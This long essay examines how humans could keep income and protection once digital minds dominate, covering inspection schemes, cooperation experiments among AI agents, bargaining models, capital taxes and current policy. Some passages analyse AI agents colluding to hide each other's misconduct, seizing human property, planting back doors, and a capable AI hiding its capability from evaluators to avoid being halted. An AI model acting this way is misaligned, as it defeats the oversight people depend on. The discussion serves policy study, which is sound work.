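Two countries that distrust each other struggle to agree on inspections because an inspector may also be a spy. Shulman proposes a joint team made up of copies of digital minds from each side. The team would run inside a program that protected its members from tampering and whose code anyone could read. All members would see the same sensor data, and each could raise the alarm without the others' permission. Their messages to the outside world would be public and too short to contain a hidden message. The team would regularly return to an earlier saved version of itself and forget what it had seen, so a country could let it into a weapons laboratory without revealing the laboratory's secrets.

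A treaty to protect humans could use the same inspection teams. Inspectors who did not care about humans could still do the job if they were loyal to states that wanted the treaty kept. A state that contributed its share would want to know that its rival was contributing too.

AI agents may suit the role of inspector better than emulations, since their operators already start and stop copies without asking them. But a copy that forgets each inspection can't learn from the tricks that nearly fooled it. Both sides would therefore have to keep training new inspectors and agree on each new version, which would give each side a chance to plant a back door.

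### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepted that copies trained for the same job would coordinate a bit better, but he saw no reason to expect this to spread to whole civilisations. Teams and firms enforce shared values far more successfully than nations do. As parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values can change, and finding and correcting every change takes a lot of resources. Minds can also coordinate badly even when their values are identical.

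Constant deletion also discards useful knowledge. A copy that spends a year in a new job learns things its siblings don't know, and there may be no way to merge what they have all learned. A group that keeps returning to one version will have a worker who is good on average but worse at each task than the best specialist. Hanson thought that property, contracts and trade could deliver most of Shulman's gains with fewer drawbacks. For example, an em could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware.

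This argument is a good reply to the idea that one superorganism would take over the economy. It is weaker against the idea of a police force made of copies, because a police force needs loyalty more than a specialist for every task. Ordinary contracts also don't stop minds that care about humans from free riding on each other.

### What AI agents can already agree on

Recent experiments suggest that selfish AI agents can limit their own competition if something holds them to their promises. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six language models to maximise their own points in four games where each player gains by cheating but all do better if nobody cheats. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two cheats get 1 each, while a lone cheat gets 3 and its victim gets nothing. If a contract makes a lone cheat give its victim 2 points, the cheat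 ends up with 1 and the victim with 2, so each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does.

The models proposed their own contracts and voted on them. In other versions of the games, they could let a mediator play for them, meet the same partner repeatedly, or see a new partner's record. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation they achieved, first with all models equally common and then after the more successful ones had spread.

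| Arrangement | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Partner's record, with details of earlier partners | 23% | Not measured |
| Partner's record only | 32% | Not measured |
| Repeated play with one partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In CoopEval, selection favoured cheats when there was no arrangement for cooperating and cooperators when there was a good one, as Bostrom's plan would require. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents could do better with contracts they negotiated themselves than with ordinary trading. But the software in CoopEval enforced every contract perfectly and at no cost, as a singleton would be expected to do in Bostrom's plan. Everyone who gained from cooperation was also a player, so the experiment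 provides little evidence about whether agents would sign a contract to help someone who had nothing to offer them.

Agents could do without an enforcer if they could read each other's code. Two programs that each cooperate only if they can prove the other will cooperate do end up cooperating, despite the apparent circularity, and no opponent can exploit them. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) tested how much information a program needs about its opponent for cooperation, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (its exact identity). With eight simple programs and one fairly cautious rule for when to cooperate, every equilibrium at 0.47 was mutual cheating. At 0.48, every simulated population ended up cooperating fully.

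Language models can already write programs that read an opponent's program and adapt to it, according to *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025). The neural network that wrote the program is much harder to read. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work showing that agents who can simulate each other may cooperate when distrust is the only obstacle, but may also find new ways to make threats. Humans have no source code to show, so if digital minds trusted only what they could read, humans would need an AI to make agreements on their behalf.

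### Agreements against humans

Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation between AI agents mainly as a danger, because agents assigned to check each other's work could instead hide each other's misconduct. Digital minds that can agree to fund human protection could also agree to take human property and leave each other's alone.

Suppose the hundred minds consider taking one unit from humans and sharing it equally. Each would gain 0.01 but lose the 0.05 it gets from humans having the unit, so they would all vote against it. If they valued a unit in human hands at only 0.005, they would all vote in favour. Even at the original value of 0.05, any group of fewer than 20 would gain by taking the unit, because each member's share would be worth more than that. Humans would therefore be safer if many minds had a say in the agreement, even if each cared only a little.

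An agreement could also outlast the reasons for it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes "treaty bots", AIs built to enforce a bargain between two parties, perhaps forever, even if both came to regret it. If such a treaty protected humans but defined them by today's genes, it might exclude children whose genes had been edited, and nobody could change the wording.

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson also notes that old software and legal codes become so tangled that each change is harder than the last, and that industries dominated by a few firms innovate less. He worries that a world government might decay in the same way, and that without outside competitors it could also suppress dissent and entrench itself. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he worries instead about a government that works well but has the wrong goal. If it aimed only to preserve itself and keep its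 residents content, it might block every rival while the population shrank towards extinction. Bostrom also warned that a singleton could make oppression global and permanent.

A singleton could also arise without an agreement. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers how the first project to build AGI might grow into a world government. If a private company built AGI that obeyed its chief executive, the result would probably be autocracy in practice. Rules that made the AGI answer to the board would help only if the chief executive could not outwit the board or collude with it.

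### What each arrangement would have to enforce

Without a world government, states could still sign a treaty with inspections, or courts everywhere could apply one legal code to humans and digital minds.

| | What it must detect | Whom it must punish | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World government | Untaxed income and hidden data centres anywhere | Any mind that breaks the rules | No outside power can correct it |
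| Treaty with inspection | Each state's total heat, land use and spending on humans | A whole state | Punishing a strong state may mean war |
| Shared legal code | Wrongs done to a particular person | The wrongdoer, in whichever court hears the case | Harm with millions of small causes |

Cheating is easiest to detect under a treaty. Satellites can measure heat, and humans can count their own dead, so inspectors wouldn't have to inspect anyone's mind. Punishing cheating is harder. If a state saved 6 per cent of its investable income by cheating and inspectors caught it half the time, the other states would have to impose a loss of more than 12 per cent of that income to deter it. They might not dare to punish the strongest state, especially if superorganisms ran it. Shulman points out that a superorganism could lose 90 per cent of its members in a war and regard the loss as routine, since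 it could soon replace them.

A shared legal code needs no central power, but it has to last even when some reject it. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models people who choose between an AI agent that cannot cheat and one that can, and who can see what others have chosen. At first, the restricted AI helps cooperative people trust each other. But it restricts only its own user, so selfish people exploit it and prosper. Cooperative people become rarer until nobody wants the restricted AI.

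The outcome can change if people are able to refuse to deal with anyone whose AI is unrestricted. In some equilibria of the model, everyone then adopts restricted AI and selfish people gain no advantage, but in others they still do. Digital minds that accepted a code protecting humans could likewise refuse to trade with those that didn't. This would work only while the outsiders needed the trade. A clan of copies that made its own chips and electricity could do without both that trade and humans, so it could ignore the boycott.

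## What could humans set up in advance?

Every protection discussed so far needs someone who can make digital minds comply, and humans are better placed to do that now than they are likely to be later. They still own nearly everything, run the courts and can switch the machines off. This section considers what they could set up now that would last even if they lost that power.

### Why a later promise is worth less

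Mohseni models the problem in two periods. In the first, humans and the AI have a deal, which humans can keep in place by halting development. If they let development continue, the two sides make a new deal in the second period, when the AI is more capable, needs humans less and bargains harder.

Suppose the first deal gives humans 19 per cent of resources, which puts them at 134 per cent of their pre-AI baseline, while the AI has a capability of 10. If development continues, capability rises to 100. The AI could then give humans 30 per cent of resources, lifting them to 150 per cent of the baseline, and still increase its own output from 8.1 units to 70. But an AI that neither needs humans nor cares about them will have no reason to hand over the 30 per cent when the time comes. If a breakdown would leave humans at 60 per cent of the baseline, that is what they should expect from continuing.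 They therefore halt development, and both sides miss the gain.

The AI can't solve this by promising to be generous, because nothing would hold it to the promise once it was stronger. If it could bind itself now to the later share, humans would let development continue. Caring enough about humans would also work, but in this example a hard-bargaining AI would need to put a weight of at least 0.985 on their welfare. Moderate care can make matters worse, because an AI that cares somewhat may give humans a better deal today, leaving them more to lose if development continues. In Mohseni's own example, wasteful halts are more common with moderate care than with none, and they disappear only when care is close to its maximum.

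Humans have two reasons to set up binding arrangements with digital minds early. The arrangements have to keep working even if digital minds later outthink whoever enforces them, and the terms depend on how much bargaining power each side has when the two sides agree to them.

Humans also have to know when to halt. If they would stop any AI that they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI does better by looking weak. Suppose permission to continue is worth 100 to it, and evaluators catch 30 per cent of attempts to hide. Hiding then has an expected benefit of 70, so the AI gains from it if the drawbacks amount to less than that. Mohseni shows that, as long as highly capable AIs are fairly rare, the ones that care about humans hide too, so concealment doesn't reveal bad intentions. He advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone, and suggests also tracking how independent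 AI is of people.

The model treats humanity as a single party with the power to halt. A company or country that halted alone would mostly help its rivals, so humans may have less power to halt than the model assumes. The model also does not specify what a binding arrangement would consist of. The candidates below mostly extend existing institutions, such as shares, taxes, land law and audits.

### Owning a share of the machines

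People who lose their wages need another source of income, and the obvious one is owning the capital that replaces them. In 1994, Hanson advised his readers to diversify before wages fell, by buying mutual funds and property or by selling part of their future wages for other assets. He advised those who couldn't do this to save more, and he gave the same advice for a future in which AI came before uploads.

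Workers could insure against losing their wages by selling part of their future earnings and buying shares with the money, but this insurance becomes expensive once investors expect wages to disappear. Suppose a worker expects to earn $50,000 a year for 40 years and offers an investor a tenth of it. An investor who expects the same and wants a 5 per cent return would pay about $86,000. An investor who expects the wage to disappear after five years would pay only about $22,000.

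Hanson's advice on property has held up less well. Trammell estimates that property makes up about half the assets of the poorest 50% of Americans, mostly their homes, which would be poor investments in an automated economy. Many people also have no assets to diversify. Hanson predicted that some people who could prepare would not, and would later demand that politicians fix their mistake. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) warned that humans without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve.

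A government could buy shares in AI companies for everyone. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, discuss a public wealth fund that invests in AI and shares the returns, and "universal basic capital", which would give people broad ownership of AI companies. They also consider windfall clauses, in which a company voluntarily commits to sharing exceptional profits. All three work as insurance because they pay most if AI earns most. They also avoid discouraging investment, which is the main drawback of taxing ordinary returns on capital.

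Property law and the government that ran the fund would enforce these claims. But people could lose them without anyone breaking the law, if a government spent the fund in a bad year or families sold shares that they could never earn back. Trammell therefore suggests that a limit on how fast people may spend their capital might be necessary, much as Americans can't draw their Social Security while they are young. He also proposes making it easier for small investors to pool their money, encouraging fast-growing firms to sell shares to the public, and requiring the rich to spend a minimum each year so that their wealth doesn't outgrow everyone else's.

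In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson recommended strongly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts to make the claims last. Older generations would save for their later years and pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. If such contracts became common enough, the fear of setting a precedent would also protect them. Hanson also expects ageing emulations to retire and become allies of retired humans who want stability. But one reader pointed out that even a little hyperinflation could wipe out old savings. A share in a company would keep its value better than a pension fixed in dollars.

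### Taxing what digital minds produce

Shares protect only people who hold them before the transition, while a tax can reach wealth that digital minds build up later. Hanson suggested in 1994 that politicians should tax uploads and their copies instead of banning them, and give the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose out. He added in a footnote that, if each copy is counted separately, this would take from the poor to give to the relatively rich.

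Who should receive redistributed wealth became a central dispute when Hanson and Hughes debated in 2006. Hughes wanted to take from the rich and give to the poor, whether they were biological or digital. Hanson asked who the poor would be. A million copies living on almost nothing are each poor, but their combined wealth may be large. A human would have a far higher income than any one copy, but would also need far more to stay alive. Hanson was inclined to count each copy separately, and thought that humans' greater needs should matter much less if they had refused the option of uploading. Hughes had made a similar argument about people who might one day refuse a cure for a disability, but he warned against treating everyone who stayed biological as undeserving.

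If uploading became cheap, a tax justified only by human need could lose support. The case for a tax that fulfilled an earlier promise, or paid humans a return on their contributions, would not depend on who was poorer.

The best thing to tax would change over time. Korinek and Lockwood favour consumption taxes while humans still do most of the consuming, because these eventually reach nearly all income without discouraging investment. Later, AI systems might own most capital and reinvest what they earn or spend it on their own goals. A tax on what humans buy would then raise little, and governments would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly.

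They compare that capital to a tree that humans harvest. If K is the AI's capital, R is what each unit grows to in a year after the AI's own spending, and τ is the tax rate, then

human income = τRK

next year's capital = (1 − τ)RK

A higher tax gives humans more today but leaves less capital to tax later. If each doubling of income matters equally to people, the best rate is 1 − β, where β is the value they place on next year's welfare relative to this year's. With β at 0.96, the rate is 4 per cent, regardless of how fast the capital grows or what the AI wants. If the value of extra income falls faster than that as people get richer, the best rate can be higher. Korinek and Lockwood give an example in which it is about 11 per cent and untaxed capital grows by 20 per cent a year.

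With that growth, $100 of capital becomes $120 in a year. A 4 per cent tax pays humans $4.80 and lets the capital grow by 15 per cent, while an 11 per cent tax pays $13.20 and cuts growth to 7 per cent. The lower tax pays less each year for the first 14 years and more each year after that. Someone who can't afford food in the second year can't wait for the larger payments, so the lower tax makes sense only once everyone's survival is secure.

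A tax on all digital minds alike would not put the caring ones at a disadvantage. But a mind that escaped the 4 per cent tax would double its wealth relative to the others every 17 years.

### Capital that can leave

Trammell thinks a global, progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) separates this claim into several questions, including who ends up paying a tax and whether countries can coordinate.

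Coordination may be the hardest part, because Trammell argues that automation would make it easier for capital to leave, for three reasons. First, faster growth would let capital shift between countries sooner. Suppose two countries have equal amounts of capital, one raises its tax, and owners send all new investment to the other. At a 5 per cent return, the low-tax country would have twice its neighbour's capital in about a decade. At 100 per cent, it would take less than a year. Second, factories that need no skilled workers can go anywhere. Third, some might operate in international waters or in space, where no country collects taxes.

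Other countries can punish a tax haven today at little cost to themselves because its real economy is small. But a haven that attracted self-multiplying robot factories might soon have a larger economy than all of them combined. Trammell offers only the "tenuous hope" that AI will be unusually good at monitoring and keeping agreements. He does expect the domestic case for redistribution to strengthen, because a government would no longer need to reward hard work and people see inherited capital as less deserved than wages.

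Owners can also hide computing instead of moving it. In the 2006 debate, Hanson imagined an upload that costs $1 a year to run but has a legal wage of $100. An upload starting a business with 10,000 workers would pay $1 million a year if he followed the law, or $10,000 plus the cost of concealment if he secretly copied himself. Stopping him might require inspecting every computer in the world that could run an upload. Hughes agreed that this would require global governance, though he expected technology to make enforcement cheaper.

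In the example, the minimum wage is a hundred times the cost of the hardware. A 10 per cent tax on the same hardware would be only $1,000, so hiding the hardware from the tax would save about a thousandth as much as evading the minimum wage. A low tax on everything is therefore much easier to enforce than a rule meant to keep digital wages high.

### A levy for eight billion people

Giving $15,000 a year to each of eight billion people would cost $120 trillion, about as much as the world now produces in a year. A low tax could not fund this at today's output.

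| What each person receives | Levy if the economy is 10 times today's size | Levy if it is 100 times today's size |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 a year | 10% | 1% |
| $15,000 a year, but half of output escapes the levy | 20% | 2% |
| What $15,000 buys today, if a third goes on land and energy whose prices rise with the economy | 40% | 34% |

Growth makes the first two rows affordable. In the example with 20 per cent growth, the 4 per cent tax on AI capital would cover both while taking about a quarter of what the capital would otherwise have added. Taxes on land and other natural resources, which can't be moved, could also cover some of the cost. Trammell estimates that these taxes could currently raise at most about 5 per cent of world income. In an economy ten times today's size, that share would pay for half of the $15,000.

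The third row hardly improves as the economy grows. Each person would need $60,000 in the smaller economy and $510,000 in the larger one, nearly all of it for land and energy. If a government promised a fixed sum of money, people would go hungry even if it paid in full.

The wait could be a problem even in the first row. The economy takes just over three months to grow tenfold in Hanson's baseline, but 50 years if it doubles every 15 years. If wages collapsed early in a slow expansion, the levy would have to be very high at first. A fund built up beforehand could provide support until the economy had grown.

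### Land, energy and air that nobody can sell

Humans could avoid much of the problem in the third row by holding the land and energy themselves, under a rule against selling either. Each person would have a permanent claim on the output of some farmland and power stations. The cash levy would then only have to pay for the other two-thirds of people's spending, at a rate of 6.7 per cent in the smaller economy and 0.7 per cent in the larger one. Digital minds would still lose the use of the reserved land, but nobody would have to collect money from them each year for the third of spending that these holdings cover.

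Such a rule would protect people from being outbid and from being talked into a bad sale by clever advisers. It would also have to ban long leases, because a family that leases out its field for 99 years has nearly sold it. The family would also have to turn down offers worth many times what the field could earn as a farm. As those offers grew, humans themselves might campaign to repeal the rule.

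Courts could enforce claims to a field, but somebody has to defend the reserve against a power that ignores the courts. In the 2006 debate, Russell Wallace proposed that an AI in control of the world should set up separate regions for uploads and biological humans and stop them from interfering with each other. Hughes replied that an AI able to do this would be a monarch, however kind, unless people could replace it. He added that there are sometimes good reasons to enter another region by force, such as stopping human rights abuses.

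A vote could also end the protection. The reader who worried about hyperinflation imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. The AIs would pay for the oxygen of everyone already alive, but later generations would have to buy their own. The reader asked what basis ten billion humans would have for disagreeing.

Humans could set up a constitution that requires their consent to any change in the air, temperature or reserved land. Hughes suggested, for a different purpose, a legislature with one chamber based on personalities and another on bodies. In the first chamber, a clan with a million near-identical copies might count as one voter. Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of fewer than a thousand people, so billions of humans would easily outvote them. The weakness is that a clan could claim more votes by arguing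 that its copies had grown into separate personalities. Humans would also need to adopt these rules before digital minds had enough votes to block them.

### Penalties that outweigh the gain

Some digital minds will try to evade a levy or a heat limit. In Mohseni's model, neglect stops being an advantage when the average loss from sanctions is greater than the share that caring minds give up.

This sets a minimum detection rate. If caring minds give up 10 per cent of their resources and monitors catch 5 per cent of uncaring minds, the uncaring minds lose at most 5 per cent on average, even if the monitors confiscate everything from those they catch. Either detection has to improve, or the penalty has to reach someone besides the offender, such as its owner or its clan.

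Penalties also have to fall on the right mind. If courts can't tell AIs apart, they will punish the wrong ones and deter nobody. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe a homeowner who lets an AI agent speed up the internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and recruits agents from other companies, and one of them breaks into a defence contractor's network. When the police arrive three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one was responsible.

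One proposed solution is a new kind of company, the A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. An action would count legally as the company's only if it carried a unique digital certificate, so courts could trace every deal to a company and its human owners. The AIs in charge would need the company's money and computing power for their own goals, so they would share control only with AIs they trusted. Those that shared it carelessly would lose their resources and fail. The remaining AIs would have a reason to obey the law, because they could lose their resources by breaking it.

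Arbel and colleagues don't think voluntary adoption would be enough, so governments would have to require A-corps by law. Even then, the threat works only on AIs that depend on resources the law can take away. Courts would also need a law that makes neglect an offence, because a company that declines to feed people has usually broken no law. If companies were required to pay a levy, courts would have a clear case against any that didn't.

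Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch, so that detection doesn't fall as neglect spreads. Human inspectors with power meters would qualify. AI auditors might not, if they were trained so similarly to the AIs they inspected that they tended to excuse the same things. Who pays the inspectors also matters. A government whose wealth fund depended on AI profits would lose money by confiscating an AI company's hardware, so broad public ownership could weaken enforcement unless the inspectors answered to someone else.

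To back up all these penalties, humans need some power that doesn't depend on digital minds. Mohseni recommends preserving humans' ability to penalize the other side if bargaining fails. Trammell suggests that people who can cause enough destruction may have real power even when they are no longer needed for production. A society could deliberately maintain a power that used to come with having a job, just as people took up exercise when they stopped doing physical work. But Trammell's example is a worker who demands $100,000 a year in return for not releasing a virus. It is hard to design a power that lets ordinary people insist on a say in the law without also letting a few of them cause a disaster.

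### What governments are doing now

Current policy deals mainly with whether humans can stop a dangerous system. In November 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei set out principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation has largely stalled in Congress. That could change when Democrats take control of both houses in January, though the White House may resist.

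The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed under it to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Hiring auditors is a step towards outside monitoring, but the companies that hire them can also replace them. Britain plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, and that he wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

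None of these measures, as announced, would provide an income for people who no longer earn. They could still help such people indirectly, because in Mohseni's model the power to halt gives humans a chance to demand good terms.

In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed protecting incomes through wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he would add long-term support, such as a basic income funded by taxes on companies or capital gains, or capital accounts for everyone. The essay doesn't say how large the payments should be or how to stop a later government from ending them. It also proposes requiring autonomous weapons to respond to court orders and legislation, which might matter to people living on these payments as much as the payments themselves.

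Governments have understandably concentrated on controlling AI, since most people still earn their living by working. But building up savings takes much longer than testing a new model. A 90-day wait might be enough for the test, but a worker who saved a tenth of their wages over that time would put aside only nine days' pay.
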